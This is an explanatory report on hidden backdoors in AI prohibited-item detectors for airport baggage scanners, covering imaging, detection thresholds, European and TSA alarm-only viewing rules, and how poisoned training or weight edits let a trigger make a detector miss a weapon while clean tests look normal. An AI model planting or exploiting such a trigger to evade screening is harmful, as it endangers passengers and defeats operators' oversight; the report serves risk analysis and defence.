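# Testing AI baggage-screening systems for hidden backdoors

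## What does the software in a baggage scanner decide, and when does a person still look?

Airports search passengers' bags for explosives, weapons and other banned objects before the bags reach an aircraft. At most checkpoints, an X-ray machine makes an image of each bag, and a trained employee, the screener, uses the image to decide whether the bag needs a closer check. Software in scanners has automatically flagged possible explosives for years, and authorities in Europe and the United States have begun to approve programs that also find guns, knives and other objects. In Europe, such a program is called automated prohibited items detection (APID) software, and the whole system is called APIDS.

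These programs are machine-learning models, which learn what a knife looks like from examples instead of following a written description. Developers feed the model many labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. A model trained this way can contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In a baggage scanner, the backdoor could make the model miss a weapon it would otherwise report.

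How much damage such a miss could do depends on whether anybody else looks at the bag.

### How the scanner forms an image

An X-ray tube sends a beam through the bag, and detectors on the far side measure how much of the beam arrives. Akcay and Breckon (2020), in *Towards Automatic Threat Detection*, a survey of research on automated X-ray screening, describe the loss as exponential. In its standard form the relation is

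I = I₀ e^(−μx)

where I₀ is the intensity of the beam going in, I the intensity coming out, x the thickness of the object in centimetres, and μ the attenuation coefficient, a number that depends on the material and on the energy of the beam. If one centimetre of some material lets half the beam through, two centimetres let through a quarter.

A thick light object and a thin dense one can produce the same shade of grey when measured at a single energy. For example, half a centimetre of a material with four times the coefficient also lets through a quarter of the beam. Modern machines therefore measure at two or more energies. Attenuation changes with energy differently for different elements, so the machine can compare the measurements to estimate density and effective atomic number, which is a kind of average over the elements in the object. A look-up table turns these estimates into the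 false colours that screeners see, commonly orange for organic material and blue for metal.

Overlapping objects can still be hard to tell apart, because a flat X-ray image combines everything along the beam's path. A knife seen edge-on behind a charger may appear as a thin line among other thin lines. Some machines take pictures from several sides. *Next major advance in checkpoint security*, by the manufacturer Smiths Detection, describes how a computed tomography (CT) scanner spins around the bag and takes hundreds of images at slightly different angles. A computer combines them into a three-dimensional model of the contents, which the screener can rotate and software can search cell by cell.

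### Looking for a material and looking for a shape

An explosive detection system (EDS) is a scanner that raises an alarm for explosive material. Explosives have no fixed form, so an object's shape is a poor guide. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) therefore requires detection to be "independent of the shape, position or orientation" of the material. It also requires an alarm when something in the bag prevents the machine from detecting explosives.

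Prohibited items pose nearly the opposite problem. A kitchen knife and a serving spoon may be made of the same steel but differ in shape, so APID software has to recognise objects by shape and appearance, at any angle and when partly hidden under other things. Smiths Detection lists firearms, knives, scissors, axes, grenades, blasting caps, ammunition and blunt objects among the categories its algorithms can find.

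Checkpoint scanners began flagging explosives automatically before they began flagging guns and knives. As late as April 2024, American scanners drew a red box around suspected explosives, but officers had to find guns and knives themselves, according to Government Executive's *TSA looks to AI to enhance x-ray screenings of travelers’ luggage* (2024).

Because the two systems detect different things, one cannot always catch what the other misses. If APID software misses a steel knife, the explosives algorithm will not catch it, because a knife contains nothing that algorithm is designed to detect.

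### From image to alarm

The usual tool for finding things by appearance is an object detector, a model that returns a box, a class and a confidence score for each object it finds. Products differ in their details, but the textbook design works like this:

1. **Candidate boxes.** The model computes features of the image, such as edges and textures and larger arrangements of them, and proposes many boxes that might contain something. Most are wrong, and many cover the same object. In a CT image the boxes have depth as well as height and width.
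2. **Class scores.** For each box the model calculates a score between 0 and 1 for every class it knows. One box might get 0.91 for "knife" and 0.04 for "scissors".
3. **Confidence threshold.** The software discards every box whose best score lies below a fixed limit.
4. **Merging of duplicates.** One knife may still have a dozen boxes around it. A procedure called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the others of the same class that overlap it too much, and repeats this with whatever remains. The usual measure of overlap is the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. Two boxes of 100 units each that share 80 cover 120 in total, so their overlap is 0.67. If the limit is 0.5, the one with the lower score goes. (Some newer designs learn to produce one box per object and skip this step.)
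5. **Alarm.** If any box of a prohibited class survives, the software raises an alarm and shows the box on the image.

The third step hides how close an object came to triggering an alarm. With a threshold of 0.50, a knife that scored 0.49 and a knife that scored 0.01 look the same to the screener, because neither gets a box or an alarm.

A detector can make two kinds of error. A missed detection is a prohibited item that raises no alarm, and a false alarm is an alarm on a bag that contains nothing prohibited. Raising the alarm threshold tends to reduce false alarms but can increase missed detections, and lowering it does the reverse. In an example with ten bags, each bag's score is the highest "knife" score the model gives to anything inside it. The three bags that contain a knife score 0.92, 0.71 and 0.38. The other seven score 0.64 (a steel ruler, say), 0.45, 0.30, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05 and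 0.02.

| Threshold | Knives found | Knives missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 2 of 7 |
| 0.50 | 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 of 7 |
| 0.70 | 2 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 7 |
| 0.80 | 1 of 3 | 2 | 0 of 7 |

No threshold sorts every bag correctly here, because the ruler scores higher than one of the knives. Whoever sets the threshold has to choose which error to accept. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.70 misses no more knives, but only because there are just ten bags; with thousands, some knife would nearly always score between those values. Akcay and Breckon give the standard terms, which are true positive rate for the share of real threats that raise an alarm and false positive rate for the share of harmless bags that do.

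False alarms are a bigger burden than the example suggests, because real weapons are so rare. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs checkpoint security at American airports, says in its *Capital Investment Plan FY 2024-2028* that it screens 4.8 million carry-on items a day. The same plan lists more than 6,500 firearms stopped in 2022, or about 18 a day. At that volume, a gun detector with a false positive rate of one per cent would raise about 48,000 false alarms a day, or thousands for each real gun, and somebody would have to deal with each one. Operators therefore have a strong reason to keep thresholds high, which means that even a working system misses some weapons, and one more missed knife would not by itself look like sabotage.

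### Who has to look at the image

Under the 2023 European regulation, the rule on viewing images depends on the machine. With ordinary X-ray equipment, a screener must view each image. With EDS equipment, either a screener must view each image or APID software must analyse it. The software may replace the screener's viewing only when used with an EDS, so an airport cannot add it to an old flat-image machine and stop having a screener view the images.

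A person still looks when the software raises an alarm. Screeners must resolve every alarm from automated prohibited items detection (APID) software to their own satisfaction, to "reasonably ensure" that nothing prohibited goes through. An explosives alarm requires a second screening of the bag by an additional method. The European Commission made an exception for explosive detection systems (EDS) that airports installed before 1 July 2023 and use without APID software. On those machines, the screener may clear the alarm unless they can't tell what the object is.

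These rules have applied since 1 April 2023. The Commission has continued to amend the parent regulation, but neither *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) nor *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) changes the two points on viewing images and resolving alarms. The 2025 regulation deals mostly with cargo, staff certification and equipment testing, and the 2026 regulation mostly with access to restricted areas and supplies for aircraft and airports.

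In a lane with alarm-only viewing, a screener sees only the images on which the software raised an alarm. The scanner builds a three-dimensional image of each bag, the explosives algorithm checks the materials, and the APID software checks the shapes. If neither finds anything, the owner takes the bag to the gate and no screener has seen the image. If the software misses a knife in the bag, the duty to resolve alarms doesn't apply, because there was no alarm.

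Smiths Detection points out that hold-baggage systems have worked this way for several years, with certification for fully automated viewing. But those systems look for explosives. Weapons matter in the cabin because passengers can reach their bags during the flight, so cabin screening relies on the shape-recognising model in a way that hold screening does not.

As a partial safeguard, random alarms send some bags to a screener by chance, whatever the software found in them. According to Smiths Detection, the European scheme has three APIDS standards, and the compulsory share of random alarms falls as the detection requirement rises, reaching 10 per cent at Standard 3, the highest. The regulation confirms that there are three standards, but the detailed requirements are in a separate Commission decision, C(2015) 8005, which is not public.

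The table uses invented numbers to show how much 10 per cent would help. The software misses one weapon in ten, a screener who views an image without an alarm overlooks two in ten of the weapons the software missed, and screeners resolve every real alarm correctly. In the last column, only the first number changes, and the software misses every weapon in some group of bags, as it might if a backdoor worked perfectly on bags that carry the trigger.

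| Way of working | Weapons that get through, per 100: ordinary software | Weapons that get through, per 100: software that misses all of them |
|---|---|---|
| A screener views every image | 2 | 20 |
| Alarm-only viewing with 10% random alarms | about 9 | 92 |
| Alarm-only viewing, no random alarms | 10 | 100 |

The calculation makes the first row look somewhat better than it should, because people and software may well find the same bags difficult, and a screener who has come to rely on the boxes may look less carefully where there are none. The gap between the first row and the other two is still large, and random alarms at 10 per cent close little of it. These alarms are mainly useful because, over many bags, they give the operator some chance of noticing that the software misses things.

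There are still serious reasons to automate. Screeners get tired, and cluttered bags slow them down and make them less accurate. CDO Magazine's *TSA to Use AI to Detect Prohibited Items at US Airports* reported that David Pekoske, then head of TSA, told a congressional subcommittee in 2024 that officers could have "well over 6 million images" to review on a peak summer day, and that constant review was very fatiguing. Screeners who see only a fraction of the images may review each one better. Smiths Detection goes further and writes that algorithms do not get tired or make mistakes, that they have outperformed image analysts in trials, and that they reduce the insider threat. But algorithms must make some mistakes, or there would be no need for standards with different levels of detection. Automation does limit the harm a corrupt screener can do, but it lets the people who build, train and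 update the model do more.

### Where alarm-only viewing stands in 2026

Frankfurt is the largest European case so far. *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security*, an announcement by the airport's operator, Fraport, describes APIDS in regular use in all terminals, on more than 50 CT scanners from Smiths Detection. Fraport calls this a first in Europe. Bielby (2026), in *Frankfurt Airport deploys APIDS software at checkpoints*, dates the announcement to 22 January 2026. The announcement followed several months of joint testing with the German Federal Police and a national certification.

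Fraport stresses that checkpoint staff make the final decision on items the software detects, so a false alarm alone doesn't get anything confiscated. But if the software misses a weapon, staff will see it on the scan only if they also view images without an alarm. Fraport says the software helps staff evaluate images, which could be true whether or not they view those without an alarm.

Smiths Detection (2026) announced in April that its iCMORE APIDS software had been certified by the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental body that organises common testing of security equipment. The certificate covers APIDS Standard 1, for use with one of the company's CT scanners. The company says this allows "true alarm-only viewing", in which operators "bypass routine image review". The software already had national approvals in the Netherlands and Germany.

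This is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier explanation, which tied alarm-only viewing to Standard 3 and described the lower standards as steps towards it. Both could be true if Standard 1 lets screeners skip images without an alarm, except for a random share larger than the 10 per cent planned for Standard 3. In that case, "alarm-only" slightly overstates what airports can do today, and the share of unalarmed bags that a person still views, which is the most important number for security, is in the unpublished decision. Approval also doesn't oblige an airport to reduce viewing, so it may buy the certified software and still have a screener view every image.

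Checkpoint CT scanners are spreading quickly in the United States. Ha Nguyen McNeill (2025), testifying to Congress for TSA, counted 968 at 255 locations in April 2025. The travel site Daily Passport reported 1,162 at 296 locations by July 2026. A CT scanner does not necessarily run APID software, which is at an earlier stage than the scanners.

According to vendors, TSA has been trying out alarm-only viewing under the name "Image on Alarm Only". SeeTrue (2026), which sells screening software for other makers' scanners, announced in June that TSA and a Department of Homeland Security laboratory had used its product in a field assessment at Nashville International Airport, after laboratory tests and an earlier demonstration at Las Vegas. In July SeeTrue (2026) reported that TSA had certified its prohibited-item software on one model of CT scanner, and that the software had been installed in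 some lanes of PreCheck, TSA's programme for pre-vetted travellers, at Indianapolis and at airports serving World Cup host cities. In August another vendor, Smiths Detection, announced a TSA certification at Level 2AB for software that assesses carry-on images and picks out "those requiring operator attention". The company describes this both as a certificate for prohibited-item software and as proof of meeting TSA's strictest explosives standard, so it is unclear which kind of detection Level 2AB measures.

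The most recent official description does not make clear whether American officers still view every image. *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Use Cases for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2026) is a working paper that the United States submitted to a regional meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency. It describes a deep-learning algorithm for prohibited items that allows officers "to focus on alarmed bags", and promises human oversight for "complex or ambiguous situations". Officers could focus on bags with alarms and still glance at the rest, and a bag in which the software found nothing may not count as complex or ambiguous.

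In ordinary lanes, an officer probably still looks at every bag's image. TSA would hardly have needed a field assessment of Image on Alarm Only in June 2026 if it were already routine. SeeTrue's description of the certified product also suggests this, since the software sends its results to the scanner's operator display, where an officer can see the whole image. During the assessment at Nashville, the software alone may have cleared some passengers' bags.

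## How can a hidden trigger make a detector miss a weapon?

A backdoor is easiest to understand in an image classifier, a model that gives one answer for a whole image instead of drawing a box around each object. Suppose a classifier only has to decide whether a bag image contains a knife. Someone planting a backdoor wants it to answer correctly on every image except those with both a knife and the trigger, which should get the answer "no knife". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks on AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first attack of this kind to 2017.

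### One training run with two goals

Training reduces a number called the loss, which is large when the model's answers are far from the labels and near zero when they match. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, a paper about training clean models on tampered data, split the loss into a clean task and a backdoor task. In simplified notation:

L = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over ordinary images + average of ℓ(f(x′), t) over images with the trigger

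Here L is the total loss, x is an ordinary image, f(x) is the model's answer to it, and y is the correct label. The symbol x′ is an image with the trigger, and t is the label the attacker wants the model to give it, here "no knife". The function ℓ measures how wrong a single answer is. The total loss weights each average by the number of images in it.

Training only lowers the total error. It has no information about which labels are true, so a false label affects the weights in the same way as a true one.

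Researchers commonly write the image with the trigger as

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

*What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) uses this notation in a study of whether explanation tools can reveal what a model based its answer on. Δ (delta) is the trigger pattern, the mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the dots mean pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The original pixel stays where m is 0, the pixel from Δ replaces it where m is 1, and values in between mix the two. For example, if a pixel has brightness 0.8 in x and 0.2 in Δ, the result is 0.8 where m is 0 and 0.2 where m is 1.

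The formula describes pasting one picture onto another, but real objects in an X-ray image add their attenuation to that of whatever lies behind them. This limits which patterns a search for triggers needs to consider.

### Why the network learns the shortcut

Knives look so different from one bag to the next that a network must combine many features to recognise them. A trigger is much easier to learn because it looks similar each time and always comes with the same label.

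Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, added a second route from input to output, only two layers deep, alongside an image classifier's main network. They trained both on a poisoned set of small photographs. Early in training, the short route was better than the main network at producing the backdoor answer and worse at recognising ordinary images. The researchers explain that a few neurons, the network's basic computing units, are enough to link a shared pattern to a label.

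Li and colleagues found a similar difference in the loss itself. For all nine attacks they tried, the loss fell much faster on images with the trigger than on clean images during the first few passes through the data, although some attacks slowed this drop. Both teams use this early difference to catch or isolate the backdoor, but only someone who controls the training can do that, so the method is not available to a buyer who receives a finished model.

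The shortcut also shows up in the confidence scores of finished detectors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, put objects in front of varied backgrounds and recorded the scores. Scores for ordinary objects changed with the background because detectors partly rely on context. A car on a road, for example, is easier to recognise than a car in the sky. The score for a trigger that the model had learned to report as a person hardly changed.

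A backdoored model can stay good at its ordinary job partly because it has spare capacity. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) describes a poisoned model as "two classifiers in one" and defines memorisation capacity as, roughly, how many irrelevant sets of inputs a type of model can memorise on top of the correct answers. In the paper's formal setting, a backdoor is possible if and only if this capacity is above zero for the relevant trigger images. A network large enough to find knives in cluttered bags almost certainly has some spare capacity.

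*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives a more exact answer by studying a model small enough to solve on paper, a single artificial neuron with a linear part and a squared part. Training on clean data gives the squared part no weight, but training on poisoned data gives it weight and makes it a detector for the trigger. When only a small share of the data is poisoned, accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changes, because the poisoning makes one class slightly easier to recognise and the other slightly harder, and the two effects cancel to a first approximation.

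The proof covers a single neuron, which is much simpler than a baggage scanner. It also assumes that the squared part points exactly at the trigger, whereas ordinary training in the paper's experiments pointed it only mostly in that direction. Still, the model shows that a backdoor doesn't have to compete with the ordinary task for the same features.

### A knife that scores 0.03

Many models first add up their evidence into a number z, which can be any size, and then turn it into a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function:

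σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, so with an alarm threshold of 0.5, the software raises an alarm whenever z is above 0.

In an invented example, a knife produces a z of 2.6, which gives a score of 0.93, and the software raises an alarm. Poisoned training has also given the model a trigger feature that adds nothing to z on ordinary images and −6 when the trigger is present. With the trigger in the image, z becomes 2.6 − 6 = −3.4, the score falls to 0.03, and the software raises no alarm. The model's evidence for a knife is as strong as before, but the trigger outweighs it.

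The same numbers show why training settles on this arrangement. The usual loss for a single answer is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. Take one ordinary image of the knife, labelled "knife", and one image of it with the trigger, labelled "no knife":

| What the model does | Loss on the ordinary image | Loss on the image with the trigger | Total |
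|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the trigger | 0.07 | 2.67 | about 2.7 |
| Lowers z by 6 for every knife | 3.43 | 0.03 | about 3.5 |
| Lowers z by 6 only when the trigger is present | 0.07 | 0.03 | about 0.1 |

By learning the trigger as a separate feature, a detector can fit both the false labels on knife images that contain the trigger and the correct labels on ordinary images. Becoming worse at detecting knives in general would also fit the false labels, but the detector would then miss many knives in ordinary images.

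In real models, the trigger feature may be somewhat active even on ordinary images. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, found that poisoning can change the mix of classes among a detector's candidate boxes, before the software removes duplicates, even when no trigger is present. Defenders can look for such changes, but the changes may not affect the alarms that an ordinary test counts.

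### Measuring the backdoor

Researchers describe a backdoored model by its attack success rate and its clean performance. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, defines the attack success rate as the share of inputs with a trigger on which the backdoor takes effect. Clean performance is how well the model does on inputs without a trigger.

The attack success rate can be high without being 100 per cent. Suppose four knives have z values of 0.4, 2.6, 5.0 and 6.5, and the trigger subtracts 6 from each. Three drop below zero, so the model misses them. The fourth ends at 0.5, which gives a score of 0.62 and still raises an alarm, so the attack success rate is 75 per cent. A careful tester would also run each image without the trigger, because a knife that the model misses anyway is not evidence of a backdoor.

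Clean performance is usually measured by accuracy for classifiers and commonly by mean average precision (mAP) for object detectors. mAP is high when a detector finds most objects, labels them correctly and adds few false boxes. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) counts a box as correct only if it has the right class and overlaps the true box by at least half, with overlap measured as it is when merging duplicate boxes. In one of its tests, a backdoor that changed the classes of objects reduced mAP to 0.4 per cent on images with the trigger.

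Wang and colleagues kept a backdoored model for their experiments only if it scored above 60 per cent on clean images and below 5 per cent with the trigger. Because they selected for that gap, their figures don't show how often an attacker would achieve it, but they show that the same model can score well on clean images and poorly when the trigger is present. A buyer can measure clean performance on any labelled set of bag images, but would need the trigger, which they don't have, to measure the attack success rate.

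### From one answer to many boxes

An object detector may have a dozen candidate boxes around one knife. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* that a box disappears only if all its class scores fall below the threshold. To hide the knife, the trigger must make this happen in every box that would otherwise mark it. If even one box remains, the software still raises an alarm.

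A trigger can affect many boxes at once because neighbouring boxes share image features. Zhang and colleagues say the model then treats the whole area as background. They mapped which parts of an image the model responded to and found that the response around the trigger faded and moved to distant regions.

Detectors can also fail in ways that a classifier can't:

- **Object disappearance:** the detector returns no box for an object that is there.
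- **Misclassification:** the object keeps its box but gets the wrong class.
- **False object:** the detector returns a box where there is nothing of that class.
- **Moved box:** the detector finds the object but marks the wrong place.

Zhang and colleagues reduce most of these to two events, a miss and a false alarm. For example, a knife reported as an umbrella is a missed knife plus a false alarm for an umbrella. The moved box comes from *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI. This US intelligence research programme built models with known backdoors so that teams could practise finding them.

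Backdoors also differ in how many objects they affect. In one TrojAI example, the detector missed one zebra but still found the others in the same photograph. Other TrojAI backdoors affected every object of a class. Wang and colleagues study scene-level attacks, in which one trigger disrupts detection across the whole image and may fill it with false boxes.

Making an object disappear is harder than some of the early research suggested. According to Dunnett and colleagues, a re-examination of published attacks found them much less effective than first reported. Misclassification attacks often left the original, correct box in place next to the false one, and several disappearance attacks failed to hide objects reliably. The one reliable attack interfered with the training procedure as well as the data. High success rates in older papers therefore deserve some suspicion, though the result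 is less reassuring if the attacker runs the training.

### What each effect would do at a checkpoint

In a lane with alarm-only viewing, the damage depends on whether the bag still raises an alarm:

| Effect | What happens to the bag |
|---|---|
| A weapon disappears | No alarm for the weapon, so a screener sees the image only if something else raises an alarm or the bag gets a random one |
| The weapon gets another prohibited class | An alarm with the wrong name on the box |
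| The weapon gets a harmless class | The same as disappearance |
| The box moves | An alarm, but the box points the screener to the wrong part of the bag |
| A false weapon appears | An unnecessary check |

Disappearance is the most serious effect, because without a box around the weapon, no one is prompted to look. Misclassification matters less than it would in a self-driving car, because a screener still looks at the image when the software labels a knife as scissors, and can see that it is a knife. If the software has only prohibited classes, it cannot label the weapon as something harmless.

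If a backdoor hides only one object, the detector can still flag a second prohibited item in the bag and send the image to a screener. A scene-level backdoor hides every object, so the detector flags nothing. A backdoor limited to one class is harder to find by testing, because a model that misses only knives when the trigger is present will behave normally in tests that use only guns, even if the tester uses the right trigger.

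For a single bag, a false alarm is safer than a missed weapon, but many false alarms can lead to missed weapons. Screeners who have just cleared fifty false alarms may pay less attention to the next alarm, and the operator may raise the threshold to get the queue moving or switch the software off.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish integrity attacks, which make a system give wrong answers on chosen inputs, from availability attacks, which make it too unreliable to use. They note that availability attacks through poisoned data usually show up in standard performance figures. A flood of false alarms that needs a trigger would not show up before the trigger appeared, but staff would then notice it within minutes. A missed knife would produce no alert for them to notice.

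Wang and colleagues mention prohibited items in security screening as an example of what a backdoor could affect. Their experiments, like those of Dunnett and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues, use photographs of everyday scenes, so it is safer to assume that the same effects would occur in bag images than that the success rates would be similar.

### Other reasons a model might miss a knife

A model can miss a knife when a certain pattern is present, even if nobody has tampered with the model. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a trained model make a mistake. The attacker starts with the finished model, or one like it, and searches for a change that exploits an existing weakness. With a backdoor, the attacker first chooses the pattern and then makes the model respond to it.

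Adversarial examples occur in many kinds of model. One possible explanation, according to Vassilev and colleagues, is that models rely on features that don't match what people see. Seddik and Seddik show that some patterns push their small model towards the wrong answer even after training on entirely clean data, and they explicitly decline to call these patterns backdoors.

An ordinary blind spot can arise without an attacker. If the training data contained few knives seen edge-on behind electronics, the model may regularly miss such knives, and a tester with enough images of them can find the problem. But a backdoored model may miss no more knives than a good model does until the trigger appears, and the person who planted the backdoor knows when that will be.

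In principle, a developer could distinguish a backdoor from the other weaknesses by retraining the same design from scratch with trusted data and a trusted procedure. This would remove the backdoor. A blind spot would return if the new data had the same gap, and new adversarial examples would almost certainly exist. Protecting the training process therefore defends against backdoors but does little against blind spots or adversarial examples.

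It is hard to tell a backdoor from an ordinary error or an adversarial example by the model's behaviour alone. Reese and colleagues write that a consistent error may come from a backdoor or from poor training, and that adversarial examples and backdoors behave very similarly. TrojAI's test teams tried to build accurate models that resisted adversarial examples, so that the planted backdoors would stand out, but false positives were a major problem throughout the programme. Many of them were ordinary classification errors. An attacker can also remove the distinction between adversarial examples and backdoors by using an adversarial pattern as a backdoor's trigger.

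*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows theoretically that, without some knowledge of how the training data is structured, nobody can distinguish a backdoor in it from a naturally occurring feature. Defences therefore have to assume something about what makes a backdoor different, for instance that it is the strongest feature in the data. Models can also pick up trigger-like weaknesses by accident, which researchers call natural trojans. A natural weakness may be as dangerous to an airport as a planted one, but only a planted one is evidence that somebody interfered with the supplier.

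### Backdoors that don't come from the data

Poisoned training data is the most common source of backdoors in the research literature, but an attacker can also add one after training. Reese and colleagues describe methods that edit a model's weights directly, which researchers have demonstrated mainly on language models. The training data can then be clean, so auditing it would not reveal the backdoor.

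An attacker can also hide the behaviour in the model's architecture, the plan of which calculations happen in which order, by altering a standard component. TrojAI left these backdoors out of its tests on the grounds that a buyer can compare the architecture with well-known published designs and ask the supplier to justify any difference. That check requires the supplier to share the architecture, and it cannot find a backdoor in the weights. A standard architecture may hold millions of these numbers, and no single one of them encodes an instruction to ignore a knife.

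## How realistic is the threat to a baggage scanner?

There appears to be no published study, in English or Chinese, of a backdoored detector for baggage X-ray images, and there is no publicly known case of a backdoor in the detection model of a working baggage scanner. The evidence for judging the threat is therefore indirect. It comes from experiments on other kinds of image and from what authorities have published about who can access a scanner's software.

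### What the lack of cases means

The missing studies probably reflect what researchers have chosen to work on. Hossain, Mahin and colleagues (2026), in *CRaFT-XDet*, trained a baggage detector on one public collection of X-ray images and tested it on two others, so somebody outside the industry could run a backdoor experiment on similar data. (Their paper does use the word "backdoor", but in a sense from causal statistics, where it refers to a way of correcting for something that influences both the input and the answer. Here that is the cluttered background of a bag, which nobody plants.)

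The lack of incidents is better evidence, because attackers have been able to read about backdoors since 2017. Reese and colleagues report that no hidden triggers have turned up in real attacks. Researchers ran TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. People have discovered malicious models in such repositories, but those carried ordinary harmful code and did not rely on a trigger.

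This should reassure airports only a little. Makers of baggage software don't normally publish their models, so outsiders can't search them for backdoors in the same way. An unused backdoor leaves no record of an attack, and even a successful attack might not leave one. If somebody later found a weapon that had got through, investigators would probably suspect an ordinary screening error first.

Researchers have found other weaknesses in screening technology. *X-Adv* (2023) showed that specially crafted objects can mislead baggage detectors that nobody has tampered with. In 2014, researchers including Billy Rios found built-in passwords in airport screening equipment, and Security Magazine's *X-ray training module hack could mask weapons contraband* reported on related work by Rios and Terry McCorkle. Mowery, Wustrow and colleagues altered the software of a retired body scanner so that it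 showed an all-clear image (*Security Analysis of a Full-Body Scanner*, 2014).

The 2014 findings concern conventional software on old machines, so they are of little use for judging today's detection models. The timing of the body-scanner study is more relevant. Mowery and colleagues describe it as the first independent security evaluation of such a system, and they published it after American checkpoints had used the scanner from 2009 to 2013. If baggage software follows the same pattern, outsiders will examine it only after years of use.

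### Backdoors in photographs and medical images

Researchers have used backdoors to make detectors miss objects in ordinary photographs, which is the effect that matters most at a checkpoint. In *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022), the attacker can alter some of the training examples but has no control over the rest of the training. The finished detector misses objects when the trigger is present. Dunnett and colleagues later found that several published attacks designed to make objects disappear were unreliable, so the 2022 study is better evidence that the effect is possible than of how often it would work.

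Medical X-rays are closer to bag images, because both record how much radiation passes through an object. In *Explainability Matters* (2021), Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues trained a model to recognise several diseases in chest X-rays. Their attacker could change the training set but took no part in the training. The backdoor worked, and the model still reached an AUROC of up to 0.85 on clean images. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A hospital that measured AUROC on ordinary X-rays would not have detected the backdoor from that figure.

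An attacker may need to change very little of the data. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), tampering with one training image in a hundred gave an attack success rate of 98.9 per cent on a chest X-ray benchmark and 91.7 per cent on everyday photographs, so X-rays offered no extra protection. The paper is mainly about a tool that combines two methods of finding poisoned training images. On the chest X-rays, the tool separated poisoned from clean images almost perfectly. In one configuration, however, the attack still worked, but one of the two methods found no poisoned images and the other did barely better than guessing.

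In *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026) planted backdoors in classifiers for brain scans and skin photographs. One of the backdoors succeeded on every test image in three model designs. They think the fixed format of medical images made this easier. Baggage scanners also produce images in a fixed format, so working with an unusual kind of image may not make a model safer.

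The skin photographs also show how a trigger can arise by accident. Of the 335 images with pen marks, 294 showed benign lesions. A model trained on these photographs could learn to treat a pen mark as a sign that a lesion is harmless. The developer of a baggage scanner could create the same problem by packing most of its training weapons in the same few laboratory suitcases. *Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening* (Liang, Sigman and colleagues, 2019) describes a prototype built with TSA funding. Its developers scanned threats in a wide range of contexts, which makes such shortcuts less likely.

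*Poisoned Lung* (2026), a master's thesis from Aalborg University, tested three kinds of backdoor in chest X-ray models and found that defences helped against some but not all of them. *Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, looked at backdoors planted in the measurements from which a medical scanner calculates its image. Baggage CT scanners also calculate their images from measurements, so a developer has to protect the raw data as well as the finished images.

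The basic mechanism should also work on baggage detectors. They learn from labelled examples, as medical models do, and nothing about X-rays stops them from learning a trigger.

The success rates from medical studies may not apply to baggage scanners. A chest X-ray shows the same organs in roughly the same place every time, while a bag can hold almost anything at any angle. The medical models label a whole image, whereas a baggage detector draws boxes around objects, and an attack has to remove every box around a weapon to prevent the alarm. Most of these experiments also changed image files on a computer, but at a checkpoint the trigger would have to come from something physically in the bag, scanned through whatever else the passenger packed. A success rate of 99 per cent in a chest X-ray study is therefore no guide to the rate in an airport, which could be far lower.

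### Who could tamper with the model, and who would notice

An attacker needs access to the model before it runs in the scanner, and then needs to get a bag with the trigger to a checkpoint. The TrojAI documentation notes that a trigger is most useful when the attacker can control it where the system operates. An attacker needs little more than a ticket to do that at an airport, so access to the model is harder to get.

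Several organisations may handle the model. For the prototype that Liang and colleagues describe, a team from Duke University and the scanner manufacturer Rapiscan collected the images, trained the models and built them into a Rapiscan scanner. In a commercial product, separate companies may do these jobs.

To poison the training data, someone must be able to add or change images or labels. According to *Ten years after ImageNet*, a review of AI research, this seems impractical in most settings because outsiders can't reach the developer's data, but many developers now collect their images from the web. Makers of baggage software can rarely do that, because the web has few scans of packed bags with weapons in them. They need images from real scanners, so the people with access are mostly employees, the contractors who pack the bags and label the images, and any partners who supply data.

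Tampered labels can pass for honest mistakes. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, a review of attacks and defences, cites datasets in which up to 30 per cent of the labels may be wrong. It also warns that cryptography can protect a dataset on its way from a trusted source but can't show that the data was sound to begin with.

A developer can check a random sample of the training images. If somebody has tampered with 1 per cent of them, a sample of 300 will contain at least one tampered image about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The reviewer still has to recognise it, and Reese and colleagues describe poisoning methods in which no single training image looks suspicious. An airport that buys only the finished product can't do this check.

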